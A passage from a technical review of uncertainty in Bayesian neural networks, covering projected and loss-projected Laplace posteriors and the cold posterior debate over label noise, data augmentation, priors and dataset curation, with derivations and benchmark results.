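Stack the slopes $J(x_n)$ for all training examples into one tall matrix $J$, with a row for every example and output. The null space contains every weight change $v$ for which $Jv = 0$. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects onto the span of the rows, so that $I - \Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector inside the null space. The projected posterior is

$$q_{\text{proj}}(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\ \alpha^{-1}(I - \Pi)\big),$$

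where $1/\alpha$ is the prior variance, as before. The covariance of the full Laplace approximation splits exactly into this matrix and a remainder, which has variance $1/(\lambda+\alpha)$ along each constrained direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The projected posterior keeps the first part and deletes the remainder.

The proof that it has no training-point variance takes one line. Every sample has the form $\theta_{\text{MAP}} + v$ with $J(x_n)v = 0$, so

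$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta_{\text{MAP}} + v,\, x_n) = f(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, x_n) + J(x_n)\,v = f(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, x_n).$$

All samples make the same prediction at $x_n$. This holds only for the linearised network, as the two-weight example showed.

At a new input $x$, the variance of a single output is the squared length of the part of $J(x)$ that lies outside the span of the training rows, divided by $\alpha$. In the earlier example of a quadratic curve through exact observations at 0 and 1, the null space has one direction, and moving along it adds a multiple of $x^2 - x$ to the curve. With a prior variance of 1, the variance at $x$ is $(x^2-x)^2/2$, which is zero at both observations, about 0.03 halfway between them and 2 at $x = 2$.

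The variance is positive whenever adding the new input's rows to $J$ raises the rank of $J$, meaning at least one new row is not a linear combination of the training rows. Miani and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this holds with high probability in networks with many more weights than training outputs. They correctly conclude that unfamiliar inputs are guaranteed more variance than training inputs, but an ordinary new picture of a coat will usually satisfy the rank condition too. Telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar new ones therefore depends on how large the variance is, and the condition guarantees only that it is positive.

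The null space can also vanish. A third observation of the quadratic curve, at any other $x$, fixes all three coefficients, so the projected posterior has zero variance everywhere, even at $x = 100$. The same could happen to a network with fewer weights than constraints.

### Projecting one batch at a time

Computing $\Pi$ directly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every training example and output. For MNIST that matrix is 600,000 by 600,000. Miani and colleagues avoid it with alternating projections, a method John von Neumann described in 1949. A weight change lies in the null space of the whole dataset exactly when it lies in the null space of every batch, so they can handle the batches one at a time:

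1. Draw a random weight change $v$ from the prior.
2. Take a batch $b$ of 16 examples and compute $J_b v$, the amount by which $v$ would move their linearised outputs.
3. Subtract the smallest weight change that cancels this movement, which gives $v - J_b^\top (J_b J_b^\top)^{-1} J_b v$.
4. Do the same for the next batch, and go round all the batches repeatedly.
5. Add the final $v$ to the point estimate.

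Correcting for the second batch usually disturbs the first one again, but by less than before. The disturbance shrinks at a rate that depends on the angles between the batches' constraints. With two constraints at 60 degrees, each round cuts the error to a quarter. At 10 degrees, each round removes only 3 per cent, so it takes about 75 rounds to reduce the error tenfold. Similar pictures tend to produce constraints at small angles, so convergence on a real dataset may be slow.

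The algorithm never stores the large matrix. It uses automatic differentiation to compute products with $J_b$ and its transpose, and it needs to compute the small inverses only once. For a network with many more weights than constraints, memory grows in proportion to the number of weights, and drawing each sample takes about as long as one training epoch for each round of the algorithm.

Stopping the algorithm early may matter for the smaller benchmarks. The last errors the algorithm removes are weight changes that barely affect the training predictions. If a network has more constraints than weights, as the small MNIST networks do, running the algorithm to convergence could remove all the uncertainty, whereas stopping early would leave some in the directions of those weight changes. The posterior in such an experiment may therefore only approximate the one in the proofs, with its width partly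 set by the number of rounds.

With 1,000 iterations and 30 samples, the projected posterior reproduced the point estimate's test results almost exactly on all four small image datasets. On CIFAR-10 both had an accuracy of 89.4 per cent, a confidence of 95.2 per cent and a log loss of 0.422. The averaging did no damage, but it also left the network's overconfidence of almost six points untouched. Its benefit was in ranking unfamiliar images by the variance of their scores. For a network trained on clothes, the AUROC for detecting handwritten Japanese characters rose from 0.664 with the point estimate's confidence to 0.867. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or house numbers the gains were at most 0.02. (The printed formula for choosing $\alpha$ is the reciprocal of the one its derivation gives. That would change the width of the posterior, but it can't affect these rankings, because $\alpha$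 rescales every variance equally.)

### Preserving the loss instead of the predictions

The exact version becomes impractical when a network has many outputs. ImageNet has about a million training images and 1,000 classes, so the exact version imposes about a billion constraints. With batches of 16, the stored inverses alone would contain about 16 trillion numbers. Miani and colleagues propose a less demanding version, the loss-projected posterior, which holds each example's loss fixed instead of its whole vector of outputs. Each example then contributes one row, the gradient of its loss, and the stored inverses shrink to about 16 million numbers. A network with 28 million weights and only a million constraints must have a large null space.

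However, this guarantee is much weaker, because the loss stays constant only to first order. That approximation is reliable only for small changes, and samples from a wide posterior make large ones. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 98.7 per cent. Raising the second score and lowering the third by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the loss constraint allows it. Changing each by 6 gives scores of 5, 6 and −6, and the probability of the correct class falls to 27 per cent, a change the exact version would forbid.

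In regression, the constraint can disappear. The gradient of the squared error is the residual times the gradient of the prediction, so it is zero when the network fits an example perfectly. If the network fits every example perfectly, the loss-projected posterior is the prior recentred on the point estimate. The lemma that the two null spaces coincide for networks with one output therefore also requires that no residual is zero.

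The small benchmarks suggest that this weakness matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, the loss-projected posterior lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 85.5 per cent and confidence from 95.2 to 70.1 per cent. It raised log loss from 0.422 to 2.643, compared with 0.465 for diagonal Laplace. Its results were also worse than the point estimate's on handwritten digits and clothes, and nearly the same on house numbers. Miani and colleagues argue that the method improves calibration because it holds the correct label's probability steady while disturbing the others, so the network's confidence falls mainly where it is wrong. But the three-class example shows how a large step can change the correct label's probability too.

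### ImageNet and CelebA

The ImageNet experiment used only the loss-projected version. Miani and colleagues drew five samples for an already trained SWIN transformer, an image classifier with 28 million weights, using 15 rounds of projections for each sample. By their formula for computation, this is equivalent to about 75 epochs of training.

| | Point estimate | Loss-projected posterior |
|---|---|---|
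| Accuracy | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Average confidence | 62.6% | 61.8% |
| Log loss | 1.358 | 1.427 |
| Calibration error | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| AUROC, ImageNet against Places365 | 0.751 | 0.756 |

Calibration improved, but accuracy fell by a point and log loss rose, a mild form of the damage the method is meant to prevent. Detection of scene photographs from the Places365 dataset barely improved. The experiment had no repeated runs and included no other Bayesian method for comparison, so it mainly shows that the algorithm can run at this size.

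The experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs labelled with attributes, is more informative. Miani and colleagues removed all images of people who were bald, wore eyeglasses or had a moustache. They trained a network with 3.9 million weights on the rest and measured how well each method recognised the missing groups as unfamiliar. They ran the same test on photographs of food. Each method could store at most 300 numbers per weight.

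| Method | Food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score of the point estimate | 0.959 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.957 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.797 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Linearised Laplace, 300 directions | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Projected posterior, 300 directions | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Projected posterior, alternating projections | 0.958 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
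| Loss-projected posterior | 0.947 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Food is easy to recognise, and most methods score similarly on it. On the three missing groups, the projected posterior with alternating projections has the highest AUROC, although its lead over linearised Laplace is about as large as the variation between runs. Linearised Laplace and the 300-direction projected posterior used the same procedure to find their constrained directions, and their results are identical at the printed precision. Deleting the remaining variance in those directions therefore made no visible difference to detection. These methods all score much higher than diagonal Laplace, which suggests that keeping the correlations helps. The experiment reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether any method preserved the training fit.

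### Measuring the variance without sampling

For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the variance is enough and no samples are necessary. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the constrained directions, the total variance over all outputs, with $\alpha = 1$, is

$$\|J(x)\|^2 - \|J(x)\,U\|^2.$$

The first term measures how sensitive the prediction is to any change in the weights, and the second removes the part due to changes that the training data constrain. $U$ is hard to store because 1,000 directions in a network with 3.9 million weights take 3.9 billion numbers.

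In 2024, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg proposed a compressed version called Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty. The Lanczos algorithm finds the directions with the largest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the GGN, and it needs only its last three vectors at any time. Sketched Lanczos compresses each vector as it appears by flipping the signs of random entries, taking a Fourier transform and keeping a random subset of the result. This approximately preserves lengths and angles, so the method can compute the second term from the compressed vectors alone. For a given error, the compressed size grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

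On CelebA, compressing each direction to a million numbers made room for 1,000 directions within the same memory limit, but the results only matched those of linearised Laplace with 300. The sketch helped more when memory was limited to three numbers per weight. Its average AUROC on the missing groups was then 0.72, against 0.67 for linearised Laplace.

The method failed badly on a network with 15,000 weights trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Its AUROC for detecting images of clothes was 0.26, well below chance, while diagonal Laplace reached 0.94. Linearised Laplace with correlations did no better than the sketch, at 0.27, so compression was not the main cause. The network has far fewer weights than MNIST has constraints, so there may be no real null space for the score to measure.

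### Leaving the straight null space

The weights that preserve the real network's training predictions form a curved surface. Some movements along it change no prediction anywhere, while others change predictions only away from the training data. Take $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x) + b$ with one training input at $x = 1$ and weights $(w_1, w_2, b) = (1, 1, 0)$. Moving to $(2, 0.5, 0)$ leaves the whole function unchanged. Moving to $(2, 1, -1)$ keeps the prediction at $x = 1$ equal to 1 but raises the prediction at $x = 2$ from 2 to 3. Only the second kind of movement contributes useful uncertainty. The companion version of Roy and colleagues' diffusion sampler follows this surface by recomputing the GGN after each step.

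Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, follow the surface without computing a GGN. They start several copies of the network at the point estimate and give each one a random direction. Each copy takes a small step in its direction and then a few steps of gradient descent on the training loss, which bring it back toward a good fit. In their one-dimensional regression example, ten copies taking 100 steps each produced 1,000 weight settings. To draw new weights quickly, they then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to map these curved paths onto straight lines.

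In that regression example, Reichlin and colleagues also fitted an ordinary Gaussian to the collected weights. It represented the uncertainty poorly, even though each of those weights predicted the data well. This is only a plot of a toy problem, but it supports the view that a straight distribution is the wrong shape for a curved set of solutions.

Reichlin and colleagues' benchmarks are encouraging but do not test for underfitting directly. On handwritten digits, their method had a test log loss of 0.12, against 0.17 for an ensemble, 0.96 for linearised Laplace and 2.42 for sampled Laplace, which is worse than the 2.30 from uniform guessing. On images of clothes, the ensemble did better, with 0.47 against 0.58. The tables omit the point estimate, so we cannot tell whether averaging improved on a single network. They also omit the projected posterior. Reichlin and colleagues acknowledge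 that their Laplace baselines did worse than in other studies, and suggest that differences in network size and training are the reason.

Unlike the projected posterior, the method also doesn't guarantee that the training predictions stay the same, because gradient descent can lower the total loss while changing individual predictions. The spread of the samples depends on the size and number of steps, so a longer walk gives more uncertainty regardless of the prior and the label noise.

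### Where linearised Laplace gets its remaining variance

Miani and colleagues contrast their posterior with linearised Laplace in a theorem. For a network with $O$ outputs, the total variance of linearised Laplace at any training input satisfies

$$\frac{O\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\alpha} \;\le\; \mathrm{Var} \;\le\; \frac{O\lambda_{\max}^2}{\lambda_{\max}^2+\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of $J$, numbers that measure how strongly weight changes in different directions affect the training outputs. The smallest is positive with high probability in large enough networks, and they conclude that linearised Laplace underfits.

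To simplify the notation, they set the likelihood's curvature $\Lambda$ to the identity matrix. With Gaussian label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the curvature is $1/\sigma^2$ for each output, so this choice assumes a noise variance of 1. Repeating their derivation with $\sigma^2$ left in gives

$$\frac{O\sigma^2\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\alpha\sigma^2} \;\le\; \mathrm{Var} \;\le\; \frac{O\sigma^2\lambda_{\max}^2}{\lambda_{\max}^2+\alpha\sigma^2} \;<\; O\sigma^2.$$

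The variance per output is always below the assumed noise variance, and it goes to zero as $\sigma^2$ does.

Laplace with a full covariance is exact for the earlier model with 1,000 weights and one training example, so we can use that model to separate the effect of the noise assumption from that of the approximation. The table shows the variance at the training input for three assumed noise levels.

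| Assumed noise variance | Exact posterior | Diagonal Laplace | Projected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 |

The exact posterior's variance is almost equal to the assumed noise variance in every row. Exact inference involves no approximation, so this variance must come from the noise assumption. Diagonal Laplace gives 500 to 1,000 times as much variance, and that excess comes from the approximation. The theorem therefore isn't evidence that linearised Laplace has the wrong shape. If the labels are nearly exact and the model assumes unit noise, exact Bayesian inference will also give too much variance, and the natural remedy is to correct the noise level.

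The projected posterior is the limit reached as the noise level goes to zero. In this limit, it is the exact posterior for the linearised network if the point estimate fits every label perfectly. Otherwise, the two have different centres, because the exact posterior shifts to remove the residuals while the projected posterior stays at the point estimate.

The two causes are harder to separate in classification. The curvature of 0.001 at 99.9 per cent confidence corresponds to a noise variance of about 1,000 in the raw score, which would give the 1,000-weight model a score variance of about 500 at its training input. Part of this variance is legitimate, because the exact posterior is also wide there, and part comes from the low scores that the symmetric Gaussian wrongly includes.

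### When the training labels are ambiguous

Miani and colleagues claim that their posterior is optimal only for noiseless data, and write that its use on high-noise data "remains unresolved". A posterior with no variance at an input with noisy labels is overconfident, as the earlier example with four labels showed.

The projected posterior is also overconfident at nearby inputs. Suppose the true quadratic curve is zero everywhere, but noise makes the observation at $x = 1$ equal to 0.5. With very light weight decay, the fitted curve is close to $0.25x + 0.25x^2$, which predicts 0.58 at $x = 1.1$. The projected posterior's standard deviation there is only 0.08, so the true value of 0 is more than seven standard deviations from the prediction.

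An ambiguous image need not cause this problem. If half the annotators call a garment a shirt and half call it a coat, the point estimate may give each label 50 per cent, and the projected posterior will keep those probabilities. But most datasets give each image a single label. If the network has memorised "coat", as with the mislabelled boot, every sample from the projected posterior will also predict "coat". The exact posterior of a model that allowed for such labelling noise could still give substantial probability to "shirt".

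## The case that the model assumes too much label noise

A model can also assume more label noise than its data contain. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that standard Bayesian neural networks make this mistake on benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose creators removed unclear images and checked the labels. If so, even a correctly computed posterior will be too uncertain about clean labels, so a better approximation will not fix the problem.

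### How one label can leave a classifier in doubt

In regression, the modeller states the expected noise directly as a variance, but classification has no such setting. The network's last step, the softmax function, turns its raw scores into class probabilities, and the likelihood is the probability given to the recorded label. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone who trusts every label and someone who knows that many are wrong might therefore use exactly the same model.

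They illustrate the consequence with a single picture and $C$ possible classes. Suppose that, before anyone labels the picture, every list of class probabilities $(f_1, \dots, f_C)$ is equally plausible. This is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over such lists whose parameters behave like counts, with every count equal to 1. Observing the label $y$ raises that class's count to 2, and the average probability of the recorded label becomes

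$$\mathbb{E}[f_y] = \frac{2}{C+1}.$$

With 100 classes, the posterior mean probability of the observed label is only about 2 per cent. The posterior density is proportional to $f_y$, the probability assigned to that label, so it is highest where $f_y = 1$ and the label is fitted perfectly. The posterior therefore underfits even when there is no approximation error.

A working classifier will be more confident than this, because its weights link different inputs, so the label of one picture is also evidence about similar pictures. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that if every input has its own independent Dirichlet prior, training leaves the predictions for new inputs at the prior. The 2 per cent figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect is in a real network.

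### The chance that a second label would differ

Adlam and colleagues measure the assumed noise with a thought experiment. One annotator has labelled the input $x$ as $y$, and a second annotator now labels it independently. The model's probability that the second label $y'$ differs is

$$p(y' \neq y \mid x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(f \mid x, y)}\Big[\sum_{y' \neq y} \mathrm{softmax}(f)_{y'}\Big],$$

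where $f$ now stands for the raw scores and $p(f \mid x, y)$ is their distribution given the first label. If the labels have no noise, this probability should be zero, which requires every function in the posterior to pass through the training data. Adlam and colleagues note that ensembles of ordinarily trained networks often meet this requirement, while Bayesian networks with standard priors do not.

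In their two-class example, each score has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1,000. The gap between the scores has a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly every function drawn from the prior is almost certain of one class. The relabelling probability is still 2 per cent, because a few functions have a gap near zero. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.01$ lowers this probability to about 0.4 per cent. With a prior variance of 1 and no cooling, the formula gives about 36 per cent.

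Whether 2 per cent is too much depends on how often people disagree. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) describes CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which about 50 people labelled each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. All of them agreed on almost half of the pictures, and at most two, or about 4 per cent, dissented on more than three-quarters. A relabelling probability of 2 per cent is not obviously excessive for such data, though 36 per cent would be. Adlam and colleagues do not compare their measure with human disagreement, so they show that a prior can imply a surprising amount of noise, but not how far a particular network's prior is off.

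### A regression example with the wrong noise level

Their regression example isolates the noise assumption. They used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that allows exact inference, drew the true function from the model's own prior, and sampled 100 data points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they set the model's noise standard deviation to 1, most test points lay much closer to the predicted curve than the predicted variance implied, and the best log loss came at a temperature below 1. The best temperature was 1 with the correct value of 0.1, and above 1 with a value of 0.01. The prior and the inference were both correct, so overestimating the noise is enough on its own to make a cold posterior score best.

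But cooling does not fully undo the mistake. Suppose the prior for a function's value at one input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation there is 2. The table compares the correct noise variance of 0.01 with an assumed variance of 1.

| Model | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct noise | 1.98 | 0.0099 |
| Too much noise | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Too much noise, whole posterior cooled to $T = 0.01$ | 1.00 | 0.005 |
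| Too much noise, only the likelihood cooled to $T = 0.01$ | 1.98 | 0.0099 |

Cooling the whole posterior makes the model highly confident in the wrong value. Cooling only the likelihood fully corrects the overestimated label noise, because a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance $\sigma^2$ at temperature $T$ is equivalent to one with noise variance $T\sigma^2$ (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026, *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*).

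The table also shows that regression is an imperfect model of the puzzle. The peak of a Gaussian is its mean, so assuming too much noise also pulls the point estimate away from the data. In classification, the peak and the average can differ, as in the example with 100 classes. They must differ for a network to fit its labels well while the posterior assigns those labels high uncertainty.

### How data augmentation softens the likelihood

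Practitioners rarely train on the original pictures alone. They also show the network mirrored, shifted or cropped versions with the same labels, which is called data augmentation. This sounds like extra data, so one might expect it to make the posterior narrower. Kapoor and colleagues show that in the usual implementation it can do the opposite. Their derivation concerns samplers that follow the gradient of the log posterior while adding random noise:

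1. At each step, the sampler takes a batch of training pictures and replaces each picture $x_i$ with one of $K$ altered versions $t_1(x_i), \dots, t_K(x_i)$, chosen at random.
2. It computes the gradient of $\log L_{ij}(\theta)$, where $L_{ij}(\theta)$ is the probability that the network gives to the label $y_i$ when shown the chosen version $t_j(x_i)$.
3. Over many steps every version turns up equally often, so the average gradient contains each version's log probability multiplied by $1/K$.
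4. Multiplying a log probability by $1/K$ is the same as raising the probability to the power $1/K$. The sampler therefore settles on

$$p_{\text{aug}}(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i,\,j} L_{ij}(\theta)^{1/K},$$

where the product runs over every picture and every version of it.

Each version counts as only $1/K$ of a label. If all versions are identical, their fractions add up to one label, which is correct. If the network treats the versions as unrelated pictures, the original receives only $1/K$ of a label, which is equivalent to a temperature of $K$. In the Dirichlet illustration with ten classes, a whole label raises the average probability of the recorded class from 10 to 18 per cent, but a tenth of a label raises it only to 10.9 per cent.

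This problem has little effect on ordinary training, because tempering does not move the likelihood's maximum. Tempering gives the prior somewhat more influence, but it mainly widens the distribution around the trained weights.

Setting $T = 1/K$ would count every version as an independent label. Kapoor and colleagues recognise that this overcorrects when crops closely resemble each other, so the right temperature lies between $1/K$ and 1. In their experiments with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, augmentation worsened the posterior's fit to the original training pictures across a wide range of temperatures. The temperature with the best test log loss also fell as augmentation became more varied. It was 1 for simple flips, which give two versions of each picture, and between 0.01 and 0.1 for crops, which give about 100. For AugMix, a method that combines many distortions, it was 0.0001 or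 lower.

If softening fully explained the need for cooling, a likelihood that handled augmentation properly should remove that need. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues, 2021) constructs such a likelihood by averaging the network's predictions over all versions of a picture, but cold posteriors still did better. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly, since annotators don't consider every possible crop before choosing a label. That is a fair point, but their own alternative, which ties the predictions for different versions together, was harder to sample from and gave no significant benefit. Softening does occur, but neither group has shown that a principled correction for it is enough to remove the need for cooling.

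### Why a wider weight prior does not help

A simple remedy would be to widen the Gaussian prior over the weights. Larger weights give larger scores, which make predictions more confident. In Adlam and colleagues' two-class example, a larger prior variance lowers the relabelling probability.

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) tested this in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. They sampled the posterior for each of the 240 combinations of 15 prior widths and 16 temperatures. As expected, networks drawn from the prior became more confident as the prior widened, starting from the minimum of 10 per cent. But at $T = 1$, networks drawn from the posterior had low confidence on the training images whatever the prior width. At low temperatures, their confidence could reach 99 per cent even when networks drawn from the prior were barely above 10 per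 cent.

Kapoor and colleagues had similarly found that no prior width at $T = 1$ matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. A prior can favour confident networks without favouring networks that are confident in the recorded labels. These results also limit what we can infer from the relabelling probability, because a low value for one isolated input does not guarantee a confident posterior when thousands of inputs share the same weights. Marek and colleagues used augmentation throughout, and their sampling runs were shortest for this experiment, so the exact confidence values are less reliable than the pattern.

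### Priors on the predictions themselves

Kapoor and colleagues instead place a prior directly on the class probabilities at the training inputs. Their noisy Dirichlet model starts each class with a count of $\alpha$, typically far below 1, so that a single label dominates. The average probability of the recorded label is then

$$\mathbb{E}[f_y] = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+C\alpha}.$$

With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, the average probability of the recorded label is 50.5 per cent. Cooling the likelihood to $T = 0.01$ gives the same average by adding 100 counts to the recorded class. In the cooled version, the probability stays close to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while in the noisy Dirichlet version it is spread almost evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. The noisy Dirichlet prior favours confidence in some class, and the label, together with what the network has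 learned from other pictures, determines which.

When $\alpha$ is below 1, this prior does not define a valid distribution over a network's weights. The Dirichlet density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. Its integral over class probabilities is still finite because the region of extreme values is tiny, but weights are unbounded. Marek and colleagues show that pushing a single output-layer bias towards infinity drives some class probabilities to zero and the density to infinity, so the integral over weights is infinite. In practice, the weights diverge during sampling. Adding a Gaussian prior would keep a single bias from diverging, but in a plain network with three or more layers the scores can grow faster than the Gaussian penalty.

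Kapoor and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the Dirichlet distribution with Gaussians on the scores. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, and $T = 1$ was close to the best. Marek and colleagues then showed that the Gaussian version changes the likelihood as well as the prior, by adding a quadratic term, so this result does not by itself show that a better prior makes cooling unnecessary. When they tested the implied prior and the implied likelihood separately, neither matched the cold posterior.

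Their own prior, DirClip, limits how much the network can gain from tiny probabilities:

$$\log p(f) = \text{constant} + \sum_{k=1}^{C} (\alpha - 1)\max(\log f_k,\, v).$$

Once a log-probability falls below the clipping value $v$, for example $-10$ or $-50$, lowering it further does not increase the density. The density is therefore bounded, and together with a Gaussian weight prior it gives a valid distribution. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 raised the training accuracy of individual sampled networks from 88 to 99 per cent. The test accuracy of eight networks averaged together rose from 89 to almost 94 per cent, nearly as good as the cold posterior. These results used the ordinary likelihood at $T = 1$, so they are the most direct evidence that correcting the noise assumption can restore the fit.

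It works less well as a practical method. When training started from random weights, accuracy collapsed to 10 per cent once $\alpha$ fell below 0.8, because the prior favours confidence in a wrong class as much as in the right one. The threshold is $1 - 2/C$ for $C$ classes, so with 100 classes it rises to 0.98 and $\alpha$ can be only slightly below 1. To use smaller values, Marek and colleagues had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

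DirClip also favours small probabilities more than confidence itself. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, the density is about 3.6 for probabilities of 99, 0.5 and 0.5 per cent, but about 1,102 when two classes have almost exactly 50 per cent each and the third is near zero. This harms predictions on test pictures. With $v = -50$, sampled networks gave the correct class a log probability below $-10$ on almost 10 per cent of test pictures, while networks from the cold posterior never did. It took an average over about 200 samples to match the test likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20. Marek and colleagues still regard cooling as the practical choice. Their sampling took 750 days of processor-core time, and this heavy computation kept them from testing other datasets or architectures.

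### The argument from curation

Aitchison gives a reason why benchmark labels might deserve more weight than a standard likelihood gives them. Imagine that $S$ people label each picture independently and that the dataset keeps only pictures on which all of them agree. A retained label then represents $S$ matching labels, and its likelihood is

$$p(Y = y \mid x, \theta) = p(y \mid x, \theta)^S.$$

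If one network gives the label "coat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single "coat" label favours the first network by a factor of 1.5, and three matching labels favour it by a factor of about 3.4. Having $S$ matching labels has the same effect as cooling the likelihood to $T = 1/S$, so a cold posterior might be correct for a carefully filtered dataset.

Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy photographs with about 50 volunteer classifications each. One dataset was curated to contain the galaxies on which volunteers agreed most, and the other was a random selection. As the temperature fell, test error and log loss changed by a factor of about three on the curated data but by only about 20 per cent on the random selection. On CIFAR-10, adding random errors to the labels removed the advantage of cooling and eventually reversed it. Cooling also made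 far less difference after training on all 50 labels per picture from CIFAR-10H than after training on one. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which Aitchison acknowledges is very similar to cooling. Together the experiments are consistent with the view that standard models assume too much label noise, but curation is only one possible cause.

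Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) gave the main reply in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. They found that, without augmentation, $T = 1$ was close to optimal on both CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs, although both datasets are curated. Izmailov and colleagues got a consistent result with more accurate sampling. If curation were a major cause on these datasets, its effect should have remained without augmentation.

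Noci and colleagues also simulated curation by using trained networks as the labellers. When they filtered only the training set, cold posteriors had no advantage. The advantage appeared when they also filtered the test set, which matches Aitchison's own toy results. This suggests that cooling helps partly because the remaining test pictures are easy, so confident predictions score well. Users who must also classify ambiguous pictures would not get the same benefit.

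Another experiment suggests that the prior contributes to the advantage of cooling. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of the house-number data, from 32,768 pictures down to 4,096. Random selection does not change how many people checked each label, so if curation explained the advantage, the best temperature would be the same at every size. But the advantage of cooling grew as the subsets shrank and the prior gained influence.

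Kapoor and colleagues answer that curation, augmentation and the prior all affect the assumed label noise, so these findings support their account. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, because if every cause counts as a wrong noise assumption, finding another cause can never count against it. The narrower claim about augmentation is more informative because it predicts where cooling should help and by roughly how much. A posterior can also underfit its training data even when cooling doesn't improve test scores, so Noci and colleagues' results on the full datasets don't rule out underfitting there.

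### Is a cooled likelihood still a probability?

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues object that a cooled classification likelihood is not a valid distribution over classes. If a network gives two classes 50 per cent each, cooling to $T = 1/2$ squares both probabilities to 0.25, so they sum to 0.5 instead of 1. A cooled Gaussian likelihood doesn't have this problem, since it is a Gaussian with less noise.

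Dividing by the total would make the values sum to one again, but it loses the benefit. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a coin that has landed heads once. Under ordinary cooling, the posterior for the probability of heads concentrates near 1. With the normalised version at a very low temperature, every probability above one half fits the result about equally well, so the posterior spreads over that range. On CIFAR-10, the normalised version never outperformed ordinary cooling.

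Another reply assigns the missing probability to an extra class that never appears in the training data. Wenzel and colleagues considered this and rejected it as incoherent. In Aitchison's curation model, the extra class represents pictures that the dataset's creators discarded because the labellers disagreed. With even odds, two labellers disagree half the time, which exactly matches the missing probability. But a complete treatment would also have to include the discarded pictures in the likelihood. Standard cooling leaves them out, and their number and content are usually unknown.

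Kapoor and colleagues also interpret a cooled likelihood as $1/T$ observations of the same label, and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats tempering as a scaled pseudo-count that leaves the posterior in the Dirichlet family. The mathematics is sound, but whether the extra observations are justified depends on the data, because $T = 0.001$ counts each label in the dataset as a thousand matching labels.

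Marek and colleagues defend cold posteriors without changing the ordinary likelihood. They multiply it by a prior proportional to the largest class probability raised to the power $1/T - 1$. The product equals the cooled likelihood whenever the recorded class is the most probable one, and the two distributions converge as $T$ approaches zero. A cold posterior can therefore approximate a valid Bayesian model whose prior favours confident predictions on the training inputs. They could not sample this model directly, because the samplers get stuck where the network is confident in a wrong class.

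### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures are associated with better performance in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a network learns from rewards which action to take. No annotators curate labels in that setting, so curation cannot explain every case. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) list too much assumed label noise among the possible causes, along with data augmentation and poorly chosen weight priors. Their prior uses a Dirichlet distribution to divide variance among the weights entering each unit, so it does not set the expected label noise as DirClip does, despite the similar name.

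A low best temperature is not, on its own, evidence that the labels are cleaner than the model assumes, because cooling can also compensate for a bad approximation to the posterior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) analyze mean-field inference in linear networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the data have no effect on the approximation unless the likelihood is cooled, even when the assumed noise is exactly right. The temperature must fall roughly as one over the square root of the width to recover the exact posterior's mean, but as one over the width to recover its variance, so no single schedule of this kind recovers both.

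## The case that the model has not fitted as well as it seems

A badly shaped posterior or an overestimate of label noise can make a well-trained network look uncertain, but sometimes the network is less well trained than it looks. It may have smoothed over fine structure in the data and included the resulting errors in its estimate of label noise. The uncertainty is then justified, but attributing it to label noise is wrong, because further training or more data could remove it.

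### How a low loss can hide a poor fit

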